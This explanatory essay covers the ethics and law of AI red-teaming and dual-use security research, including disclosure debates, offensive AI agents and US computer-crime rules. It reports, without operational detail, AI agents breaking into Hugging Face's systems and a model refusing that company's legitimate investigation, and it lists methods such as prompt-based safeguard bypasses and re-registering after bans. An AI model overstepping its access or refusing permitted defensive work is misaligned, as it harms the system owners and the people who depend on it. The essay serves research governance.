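# Defensive, authorised and non-operational AI safety research: what the rules require and how they are enforced

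## What do defensive, authorised and non-operational mean?

Some AI safety researchers try to make AI systems misbehave, measure how far the systems can help with dangerous tasks, and look for where safeguards fail. Developers need the results to repair weaknesses, and governments need them to judge risks, but criminals can read them too. Security testers, ethics boards, lawmakers and AI companies therefore attach conditions to such work. Three of these recur: the work should serve defence, someone entitled to permit it should have done so, and what researchers publish should be of little use to anyone who wants to do harm.

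Research has a defensive purpose when it is designed to help someone prevent, detect or repair a harm and its results reach people who can do so. A study designed to help detect fraud meets only the first condition if its results never reach anyone who can use them.

Research is authorised when someone with the right to permit it has done so in advance and within stated limits. These limits, called the scope, are the systems, actions and period that the permission covers.

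A report is non-operational when it gives readers enough detail to judge the finding but not enough to carry out the harm. The term describes the report, not the experiment, so a team may run a working attack inside a closed test network and still publish a non-operational account of it.

### Basic terms

Most of this work is dual-use research, meaning its results can serve both protection and harm. Methods for finding software flaws are the usual example. *Hephaestus* (2026), a proposal for an AI system to carry out cybersecurity research, calls the dual-use problem in that field "intrinsic rather than peripheral" because many of the abilities that good security research needs are also useful for attack. If that is right, researchers cannot avoid the problem by choosing safer topics, and much depends on how they control permission and release.

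Uplift is the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from a tool or a piece of information, compared with what they could do without it. A chatbot that explains something a library book explains equally well gives little uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how language models handle cybersecurity requests, includes a closely related measure called the Task Weaponization Score, which estimates how far a model's answer would reduce the effort still needed to misuse it. The score is assigned to an answer, so it differs from uplift, which depends on what a particular person could already do.

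An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. An accurate account of a weak safeguard can be an information hazard even if its author means well. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, cites an example from OpenAI's description of its work with outside testers. The testers may discover techniques that would enable misuse, and those techniques then need protection.

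Those testers were red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a red team in the security field is a group authorised to imitate an attack on an organisation. In AI, "red teaming" also covers outsiders probing a released product, with or without the explicit consent of the company that made it. The term therefore does not imply that anyone gave permission. Much red teaming of AI models looks for safeguard bypasses, commonly called jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safety measures exist to prevent.

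### One study in four versions

Suppose that a team wants to know whether a chatbot helps people write fraudulent messages. The team recruits volunteers, explains the study to them, and asks half to write with the chatbot and half without it. Other volunteers read the messages, mixed in with genuine ones, and mark those they would have believed. If they believe 45 in 100 of the unaided messages and 60 in 100 of the aided ones, the uplift is 15 percentage points. (The study and its numbers are invented.)

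In the version that meets all the conditions, a bank's fraud department has agreed to use the results to improve its filters. The chatbot's developer has consented to the tests in writing, and an ethics review board has approved the work with volunteers. The published paper gives the study's design, the number of participants and the scores. It leaves out the volunteers' requests to the chatbot and its replies, which go privately to the bank and the developer. Each later row of the table changes only one feature of this study.

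| Version of the study | Defensive | Authorised | Non-operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank uses the results, developer has consented, paper omits requests and messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sales firm takes the bank's place | No | Yes | Yes |
| The team breaks the developer's terms | Yes | No | Yes |
| The paper prints the requests and the best messages | Yes | Yes | No |

The sales firm wants to know which chatbot writes the most persuasive messages to strangers, and it keeps the detailed results to itself. The developer knew about the client and consented anyway. The paper contains nothing a fraudster could copy. But nobody has arranged for the findings to reach anyone who would use them against fraud, so the study has lost its defensive purpose.

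The third row returns to the bank example, but this time the team uses ordinary customer accounts and tries to get round the chatbot's safeguards without asking permission. This work is unauthorised even if the team means well. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of several large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, prohibited much research of this kind.

One permission also cannot replace another. If the team went on to send its messages to a company's staff to see who responded, the developer's signature would not be enough, because the developer has no right to consent for those employees. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a statement of ethical principles for computing research, discusses research on deceptive email. Under the US rules for research on people, a review board can waive the need for consent. A researcher may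 also ask to skip the explanation that participants would normally receive afterwards, arguing that learning of the deception would hurt them more than a real fraud would. The board has to weigh that argument against the value of the knowledge. A researcher with a waiver may still be legally liable, because privacy and trespass statutes can require the consent of the people communicating or of the system's owner.

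The last row restores every permission and adds an appendix with the full set of requests and the messages that deceived most readers. The bank still benefits, but a stranger can now copy the appendix, and the developer's consent to the test doesn't prevent that.

*xOffense* (2025) introduces an AI framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to its ethics statement, the framework is intended to support defence, and its use is restricted to authorised assessment, research and training. The experiments ran only in isolated, publicly available test environments. But the statement also acknowledges that the framework may make offensive operations easier, including the large-scale discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The isolation protected other people's machines during the study, but it does not limit what others might do with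 the framework later. The restriction to authorised use is an instruction to future users whom the researchers may never meet. The claims of defensive purpose and authorisation may both be sound, but it would still be doubtful whether the work is non-operational.

### Degrees and evidence

The table's plain "yes" and "no" are a simplification. Each condition admits of degrees, and a study can satisfy one weakly and another well.

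A declaration of intent is the weakest evidence of defensive purpose, because an attacker could write the same sentence. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), which deals with how an AI system should handle risky requests, favours context that is hard to fabricate, such as a verified institutional affiliation. An affiliation is better evidence, but it shows who a person is and only indirectly what the work is for. A named beneficiary is better still, especially one who has agreed in advance to receive the results and has the power to act on them. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends that testers settle beforehand which decision their evidence will inform and who owns that decision. Otherwise the exercise can produce "a compelling report that nobody is responsible for acting on". Many studies offer something between a declaration of intent and a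 named beneficiary. For instance, the ethics statement of *CyberDualEval* gives its benefit as safer decisions about releasing models, which describes a class of beneficiaries that any developer could belong to.

Evidence of authorisation has a more settled form, because security testers have needed it for a long time. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) set it out in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication 800-115. NIST wrote the guide for federal agencies, and other organisations may adopt it voluntarily. Its central instrument is the rules of engagement, a document that testers and the organisation agree before a test begins. The guide's template has places for:

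- the purpose of the test, its boundaries and its known risks;
- the testers by name, their schedule, and the locations and equipment they may use;
- the systems they may test, and an "exclude list" of those they may not;
- the actions they may and may not take;
- the criteria for halting, and the procedure for starting again;
- the handling of data, the reports due, and the signatures of those accountable.

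At a minimum, the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management should sign. The organisation might exclude a payroll database from testing because it cannot risk the database failing. The guide says prohibited actions should be stated explicitly enough to leave "no room for interpretation". Testers who are unsure about scope during the work should ask a contact the organisation has named in advance.

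Penetration testers do things that an organisation's own policies usually forbid, and the signed rules of engagement authorise them to do so. The signatory can authorise only what they have the right to permit. Where part of a network belongs to another company, Scarfone and colleagues note, that company usually has to consent in writing as well. Even a covert test is carried out with the knowledge and approval of upper management, although the organisation's technical staff do not know about it.

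Authorisation can fall short of this to varying degrees. A company may publish a general policy that welcomes some kinds of testing, or an employee may agree verbally without the authority to do so. AI systems add a complication because "the model" seldom refers to one fixed thing. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* treats the 2008 guide as a sound structure that predates modern generative AI, and adds items to it: the model's version, safeguards, connected tools and data sources, and memory, and the user's role. Permission to question a chatbot, for example, does not establish whether the tester may also access a mailbox connected to it.

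A list of what the researchers withheld is the natural evidence that reporting is non-operational. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) gives an unusually clear list. The paper studies the ability of AI systems to produce exploits, which are working means of taking advantage of a flaw, and some of its material consists of vulnerabilities that are not yet public. The researchers reported the real vulnerabilities privately. They left the private targets, exploit instructions, patches and raw trajectories (step-by-step records of what an AI agent did) out of the public release. Patches belong on such a list because a repair can reveal where the flaw was. The release still includes anonymised outcomes and aggregate analyses that other people can reproduce, but the paper acknowledges that independent teams are less able to run the experiments again.

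How much a report has to leave out depends on the uplift it would give a likely reader. A general description may be useless to a beginner but give a specialist the one piece they lacked. Details of a flaw also generally become less dangerous once the system's owners have fixed it, and the restriction in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* rests partly on disclosure still being pending. Researchers can publish a summary and put exact requests and outputs in a restricted annex for the people who must fix the problem. Longpre and colleagues report that AI researchers differ widely on whether to release findings, methods or prompts at all.

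### Where the conditions come from

The conditions have separate histories. The requirement for written permission with a scope comes from security testing. The 2008 guide also contains a small part of the rule on publication. It treats the results of any security test as sensitive because they identify weaknesses an adversary could exploit.

*The Menlo Report*, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, set out a broader framework based on research ethics. It took three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding American text on research with human participants, and added a fourth.

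Respect for Persons requires voluntary participation, informed consent, and consideration for people who are affected by a study but are not its targets. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm, assess risks and benefits systematically, and seek the best probable balance between them. Justice requires researchers to choose subjects fairly and spread burdens and benefits equitably. The added principle, Respect for Law and Public Interest, requires legal diligence, openness about methods and results, and accountability. Legal diligence here extends to contracts and other private agreements, so it covers a company's terms of service.

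The principles only partly overlap with the three conditions. Beneficence comes closest to defensive purpose, but a study could satisfy it by adding to general knowledge, even if no defender planned to use the results. Beneficence also applies to publication. *The Menlo Report* includes malicious actors among the stakeholders a researcher must consider, because published results can give them a "blueprint" for widespread harm and because they may exploit a newly disclosed flaw before others can repair it. The principle of openness favours publication, but the working group left the balance to judgement. It placed ethical conduct between averting every risk, which would discourage useful research, and ignoring risk altogether.

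A third approach comes from biology. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) traces the category "dual-use research of concern" to the life sciences, where it began as a way to manage work that someone could use for biological warfare. Others have since extended it to AI. The paper suggests that applying it to penetration testing would mean some high-consequence capabilities need oversight similar to biosafety levels, the graded precautions used in biological laboratories. This approach classifies research by what its results would make possible, regardless of the motives or permissions of the people who produced them. Export law treats objects in a similar way. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and sensitive technology, has classed intrusion software as a controlled dual-use item since a 2013 amendment.

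No single code appears to set out all three conditions. The combined norm draws on these traditions, the law and company terms. Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* that computer security also has no generally accepted ethical standard of its own. Conferences in the field refer authors to *The Menlo Report*, but the Department of Homeland Security has marked it as archived and has not replaced it.

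Several texts state part of the norm. The ethics statement of *CyberDualEval* gives a defensive purpose and limits release to "only for lawful, authorized safety research", and OpenAI's contracts also mention defensive and authorised use. The AI Research Center's own programme excludes publishing harmful exploit instructions. The US Department of Justice's definition of good-faith security research, which Longpre and colleagues adapt to AI, covers testing done solely to find or correct a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, where the resulting information serves primarily to promote security or safety. This definition depends on the researcher's purpose and care. It does not require the owner's permission or list what a published paper must leave out.

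## Why restrict research on attacks, and why publish it?

People who want to restrict research on attacks and people who want to publish it mostly agree that it can help both defenders and attackers. They disagree about which of the two it helps more and who should be trusted to decide whether it is published.

### How true information can cause harm

Much of the vocabulary used to argue for restriction comes from *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011). A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough to guide a well-prepared reader without specifics. Merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. In the invented study of chatbots and fraudulent messages, the appendix of successful requests would be a data hazard. The finding that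 the chatbot makes fraud more convincing would be an idea hazard, which would remain even if the team removed the appendix.

A paper can help attackers even when, as researchers often say in defence of publishing, everything in it is already public. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a paper that picks out the most potent ones saves them the search. This is a particular problem for defensive research, because a ranking of a system's worst weaknesses helps attackers for the same reason it helps defenders.

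Research can also create a hazard before anyone publishes it. Bostrom's example is military research, in which a country develops a weapon and its enemy steals or copies the design. This is a reason to restrict some research itself, and one of the mildest responses he lists is to invest less in discovering certain things.

Bostrom catalogued these harms without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of information. In many cases, he thought, the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because ignorance is also dangerous. Suppression can also backfire, as it did in the 1980s when *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered rather dull, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He cited Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt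 claims that secrecy is necessary. He also described a "norm hazard", in which researchers who allow themselves convenient exceptions to truthful reporting may weaken the norm. The catalogue is therefore a reason for researchers to check for harm before publishing, but not a sufficient basis for deciding whether to publish.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even people who weigh the risks honestly will sometimes get them wrong, and publication is hard to reverse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when several well-meaning groups could each take the same risky step alone. One of its examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism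 and published it because they believed secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

In the model, each group estimates the value of a release with some random error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Suppose the release is in fact harmful, and each of N groups has a probability p of misjudging it. The probability that at least one group releases it is then:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 groups each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 64%. With one group it would be 5%, and with five groups about 23%. The risk grows with the number of groups even if none of them is careless or selfish, because the most optimistic group's judgment determines whether a release happens.

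The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one time in ten, misleading evidence reaches all the groups and gives each a 50% chance of error, and that the rest of the time no group errs. Each group still has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance of at least one wrongful release falls from 64% to about 10%, because the errors now occur together. AI research groups read the same papers and use similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated to some extent. Correlation also makes mistakes harder to catch, because when a group asks the others for a second opinion, they may have made the same mistake.

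Treating groups as independent also ignores what they can learn from each other's silence. If a team knows that nineteen others have the same result and none has published, it has a reason to doubt its own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues base their remedy, the "principle of conformity", on this kind of restraint. Groups can pool their evidence and reasoning, although that may be impossible when the evidence is itself the hazard. They can require a larger expected benefit before acting alone, which should grow with the number of groups. Or they can defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. The paper's precedents come from biology. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety guidelines, which it did in February 1975.

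The same calculation applies to vetoes. If a useful study needs approval from 20 bodies, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 64%. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling". The curse is therefore an argument for deciding jointly, rather than letting one researcher publish alone or any single reviewer stop a study.

The paper also raises an objection to its own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, treats this concession as a serious weakness in the paper's argument.

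Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that earlier scholars were often too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse may have offset that bias, though they think the bias is probably weaker in science today. But these replies are conjectures too. According to Partnership on AI, an organisation that develops shared practices for the field, publishing helps AI researchers' careers, while competition gives companies a reason to keep work secret. A researcher who expects colleagues to be over-cautious has less reason to defer to them.

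### The case for openness

Defenders cannot repair a weakness they do not know about. A private report may reach the maker of one product, but other companies' products may have the same weakness, and customers may want to switch off a feature until it is safe. Publication reaches all of them, including defenders the researcher has never heard of.

People in computer security have argued for decades about whether to publish vulnerabilities. Scott Culp of Microsoft called publishing them "information anarchy" and said that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier reported in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). In *Debating Full Disclosure*, Schneier replied that this position rests on two false assumptions: that attackers can't find flaws on their own, and that companies will spend time and money fixing flaws nobody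 knows about.

There is some evidence that disclosing software flaws gets them fixed sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used data from CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, and the security site SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The data are two decades old and come from conventional software. They also measure only how fast vendors responded, not how many attacks took place in the meantime.

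*"Faux" Disclosure*, a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, objects that vendors respond to the threat of disclosure, so a researcher may not need to publish while the vendor is working on a repair. If that is right, a private report with a deadline can keep most of the pressure on the vendor without giving attackers a head start. The threat would stop working, though, if researchers never published when a vendor ignored them.

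The claim that attackers already know the methods is sometimes well supported. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how easily material posted online can influence which sources AI search tools cite. It finds that firms already sell this as a service, and argues that would-be manipulators can buy the know-how while defenders need the measurements to decide what to fix first. The case for publishing is stronger because the paper withholds the tools that would directly make manipulation easier.

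*AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, similarly argues that if researchers stopped publishing red-teaming tools, only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. This is plausible for well-funded attackers who can build their own. Less capable attackers may depend on what others release, and a published tool could help them substantially.

Openness also lets other people check the evidence. Partnership on AI warns that without it, researchers may fall into groupthink and miss errors that reviewers would have caught. It also says a company could present a restrictive release policy as responsible when the real aim is to protect its intellectual property. A developer's assurance that its safeguards withstood testing is weak evidence if nobody outside the company can examine the tests. As a partial solution, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and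 Alignment Research* (2026) proposes separating openness about evidence from openness about capability by sharing sensitive material only with vetted people who can repeat the work. The public would then have to trust whoever chose those people.

### Who gains more from publication?

These arguments are stronger in some fields than in others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined them in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* after a dispute over GPT-2, OpenAI's text-generating model. In February 2019 OpenAI said it would not immediately release the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University replicated a version and published it to show that withholding the model was futile. A University of Washington team released code for Grover, a model they had designed to write fake news, and argued that defenders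 needed to study the threat. Many of the arguments for release came from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether they also applied to AI.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would obtain the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. The most capable attacker is a poor guide to this, because a state agency may be able to reproduce a result that is beyond most criminals. Researchers often argue that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument even when the prediction is correct, because if every team relied on it, every team would publish. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

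Attackers must also be able to use what they read. They have to come across the research and understand it, and they may still need money, equipment or skills that the paper does not provide. Some defensive knowledge is easy to use in an attack. For example, the design of a detection system can show how to avoid detection. Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new insight mainly helps experts who had almost reached it, while finished code helps people with less skill. Releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, helps people who could not afford to train it.

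The same questions apply to defenders. A large platform with many AI researchers may already know what a paper reveals, in which case publication adds little to its defences. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many more people will start work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can spread. A website's owner can fix a flaw in one place. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and knew of no simple and complete remedy short of replacing master-key systems building by building.

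The more severe the possible harm, the larger the result in either direction. The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a paper could slightly increase misuse and still be worth publishing.

Most of these factors favour disclosing ordinary software flaws. Attackers can often find them independently, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it. AI misuse often exploits human habits instead. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Partnership on AI points out that a researcher who discovers how to make realistic fake video may have nobody to notify, because the weakness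 lies in human vision.

Publishing a generator can help others build detectors, which is a common argument for publication, but developers can also train a generator to evade a detector. In the Grover experiments, the fake articles that got past the detector were harder to identify unless the researchers retrained it on many new examples. Detecting cloned voices might also require companies to monitor ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

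AI research is too varied for this comparison to settle every case. A safeguard bypass in a chatbot that runs only on its developer's computers is closer to a website flaw than to voice fraud, because the developer can change the system for all users at once. Software repairs can also be less final than the comparison suggests. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* tested AI systems as both attackers and repairers. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18%) after the original exploit had stopped working, although some intervals covered unfinished repairs and the intervals were not independent of one another. A researcher deciding when to publish needs to know whether the repair withstands new attacks as well as the original one.

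### Comparing expected harm

A simple calculation can combine the main factors. Expected harm is the loss from each successful attack multiplied by the expected number of successful attacks. If the loss per attack is the same whether or not researchers publish, only the number of attacks matters:

attacks = (weekly rate before protection × weeks before) + (weekly rate after protection × weeks after)

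Suppose a few attackers already know about a flaw and carry out two successful attacks a week, and publishing the flaw would raise this to ten a week. All the numbers in this example are invented, and it covers one year.

In the first case, the developer can repair the flaw quickly once it tries. The developer takes 30 weeks to notice and repair the flaw if the researchers stay silent, but if they publish, public pressure leads to a complete repair in four weeks.

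In the second case, no complete repair exists. Publication prompts people to develop a partial defence, which arrives after ten weeks and stops 30% of attacks, reducing them from ten a week to seven. If the researchers stay silent, nobody develops the defence.

| Flaw and decision | Before protection | After protection | Attacks in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repair, stay silent | 2 × 30 = 60 | 0 × 22 = 0 | 60 |
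| Quick repair, publish | 10 × 4 = 40 | 0 × 48 = 0 | 40 |
| No full repair, stay silent | 2 × 52 = 104 | None | 104 |
| No full repair, publish | 10 × 10 = 100 | 7 × 42 = 294 | 394 |

Publishing prevents 20 attacks in the first case and causes 290 more in the second. In the first case, at ten attacks a week, publishing stops being the better choice if the repair takes more than six weeks to reach users. A private report could do better than either row of the table. If it led to a repair in six weeks while the rate stayed at two attacks a week, there would be only 12 attacks.

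In the second case, the partial defence would have to stop about 99% of attacks for publication to lead to no more attacks than silence. But the answer changes if more attackers already know about the flaw. If there were eight attacks a week before publication instead of two, silence would lead to 416 attacks in the year and publication would still lead to 394, so publication would be slightly better. The claim that "attackers already know" therefore needs evidence about how many know and how many more would learn. In practice, researchers seldom have good estimates of these numbers, and an error in one can reverse the decision.

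### When the published tool is an AI agent

Andreas Happe, Jürgen Cito and Jasmin Wachter argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that AI agents shift the balance towards attackers, at least in the short term. They consider agents that carry out penetration tests on their own, each combining a language model with software that gives the model tools. Nobody can fully predict what such an agent will do or how far its effects will reach. The range of possible users is also uncertain, because running an agent takes much less skill than attacking a system by hand.

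Earlier tools were usually unpredictable in only one of three respects, which were their behaviour, their impact and who used them. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, gave many more people access to attacks, but its contents were limited and its operator chose the target. Controls on the other two factors could compensate for the unpredictable one. Happe and colleagues argue that this compensation fails when all three are uncertain at once.

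Agents also weaken the usual compromise between secrecy and openness. Someone who writes a tool to exploit one flaw can wait to publish it until the vendor has fixed the flaw. There is no single vendor to warn about an agent that searches for flaws in whatever system its user chooses, and no fix would make it harmless, so it resembles the second case in the calculation. Researchers can still report each flaw the agent finds, and Happe and colleagues say they must, but those reports do not make the agent safe to release.

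Researchers often answer that their prototypes are too weak for real attacks. Even if that is true at publication, it may not be true a year later, because users can replace the language model and keep the rest of the prototype. Cochise, a prototype by Happe and Cito, improved 16- to 25-fold with a newer generation of models that did not exist when it was first published.

A different objection is that defenders can use the same agents. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. It attributed 271 fixes in a single release to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Happe and colleagues accept that agents may help defenders in the long run, but someone has to review what the agents find. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking tool, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in early 2026 after receiving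 many poor AI-generated ones. The share of valid reports had fallen from about 15% to 5% in 2025. The reports have since improved so much that the maintainers now spend hours a day on good ones. This improves security but still takes up their time, and an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw.

Direct tests of AI systems do not show a general advantage for attackers. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, average repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of the five non-public software environments and lower in the other three. The scores are only roughly comparable because attack and repair had different criteria for success. The claim that attackers have a short-term advantage therefore depends less on what AI systems can do than on costs, the number of new users and the time defenders need to respond.

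Restriction also hinders defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Criminals can download such models too, and Happe and colleagues concede that ethical norms do not bind people who intend to break the law.

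They generally favour open weights because these give defenders access and allow scrutiny. But for models with offensive cybersecurity capabilities, they recommend keeping the weights closed and giving access to customers whose identity the provider has verified. A company in Hugging Face's position would benefit only if it had passed the identity check before the attack or could pass it within hours.

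## Who can give permission to test an AI system?

A company may let a researcher use a restricted model after verifying their identity, but the researcher still needs permission for whatever they plan to test. The system's owner must consent, and the test must usually also comply with the access provider's terms of service, a contract that every user accepts. Criminal and copyright law apply regardless of what the owner and the researcher agree.

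Computer-crime laws mostly punish unauthorised access, so access with the owner's consent is usually not a crime under them. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gives this consent through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. It declares research within its policy to be "authorized" under US computer-crime and copyright law, and grants a limited exemption from its own site policies. But an owner's consent does not legalise acts that the law prohibits for other reasons, such as making sexual images of children. A company can also close a researcher's account for legal acts that break its terms.

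Many AI systems have more than one owner. Suppose an insurer runs a customer-service chatbot on a model rented from a developer. The developer can permit tests of the model on its own service. It can't permit anyone to attack the insurer's chatbot, because the chatbot and the customer records connected to it belong to the insurer. The insurer can permit that attack, but if its contract with the developer forbids attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, the researcher needs the developer's agreement too. Developers also need permission when their own tests involve another company's systems. In July 2026 OpenAI could authorise a test of its own agents, but only Hugging Face could have authorised them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

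### US computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, prohibits people from accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the Act, and companies can sue. Longpre and colleagues warned that AI developers could use it to sue researchers who accessed a model in an unintended way, though they noted that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated. They also cited *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, which OpenAI tried to have dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

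Researchers' main protection from federal prosecution is a Justice Department policy, not part of the Act. On 19 May 2022 the department revised its instructions to prosecutors, which appear in its manual as *9-48.000*. Prosecutors should now decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

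The policy also bars prosecutors from charging someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public. This part probably matters more to people who test chatbots. The department's examples include embellishing a dating profile and using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them. For such a charge, code or configuration must divide the computer into separate areas, and the defendant must have knowingly entered an area that was closed to them. A person who has their own account on a service but opens someone else's could meet that description.

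If the team in the invented fraud study broke the developer's terms, it would not face federal charges for that breach alone. But if the developer expressly withdrew permission, for example through "unambiguous written cease and desist communications" that the team received and understood, the department would treat further access as unauthorised. It is less clear whether an automated suspension notice would have the same effect.

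The team could still argue that it acted in good faith, but the outcome would depend on the prosecutor's judgement. The policy gives defendants no enforceable rights, and legal experts told Krebs on Security, a news site, that researchers could not use it as a defence in court. The law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* that the policy does not affect civil lawsuits under the Act or state computer-crime laws. The firm also questioned how much the revision would change prosecutors' decisions. When the department announced the revision, the deputy attorney general said the department had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith security research.

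The Act has not been changed to match the policy. In March 2026 the White House published a cybersecurity strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, and some newspapers read this as permission for companies to hack back. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) replied that a strategy document cannot amend a criminal statute.

### Copyright law and harms other than security flaws

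Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, can grant exemptions every three years. AI researchers petitioned for one to cover research on bias and other aspects of trustworthiness. The Librarian refused it in 2024, although the Justice Department and members of Congress had written to the Copyright Office in favour of specific legal protections for AI research.

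The reason for the refusal partly helps researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which worked with a group that had asked for clarification, the Copyright Office concluded that Section 1201 does not apply to several common methods. These include using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how quickly a user can send requests. A company that threatened to sue under Section 1201 over one of these methods alone would have a weak case.

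A refusal based on this reasoning still protects researchers less than an exemption would. Those who break encryption to study something other than security probably still violate Section 1201. The decision also does not affect other laws or a company's terms, so the same act can be allowed under one and prohibited under another.

| What the researcher does | Developer's terms | Section 1201 | Federal charging policy |
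|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to bypass safeguards from their own account | Often prohibited | Not circumvention | Breaking public terms is not enough for a charge |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Developer may ban the new account too | Not circumvention | Unauthorised if the developer has expressly revoked access |
| Enters another customer's account | Prohibited | Depends on the method | May lead to a charge, unless it was good-faith security research |

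Most of these protections were designed for security researchers. The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". AI researchers also test whether systems discriminate, give inaccurate answers, or produce toxic language or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that such work may count as neither security nor safety research, and that companies' disclosure policies generally exclude it too.

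Suppose two researchers study a recruitment chatbot, and both go beyond the access they have. One finds a way to read other applicants' CVs, which is a security flaw. The other submits identical CVs under men's and women's names and finds that the chatbot ranks the women lower. The first has a good claim to protection under the 2022 policy, but the second may have none, even though an employer would want to know about both problems.

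The gap may be narrower in criminal law than this example suggests. A researcher who only sends questions to a public chatbot does not commit a federal crime merely by breaking its terms, so they may never need the exception for good-faith research. They are more likely to need it if the study involves breaking encryption or entering restricted parts of a system. The gap also leaves researchers more exposed to lawsuits and account bans.

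The Justice Department has known about the problem since at least 2024, when, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*, it was revising its guidance on vulnerability disclosure to encourage AI red teaming. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, but had not received that guidance when it launched its own framework in January 2026.

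### Terms of service and the 2024 proposal

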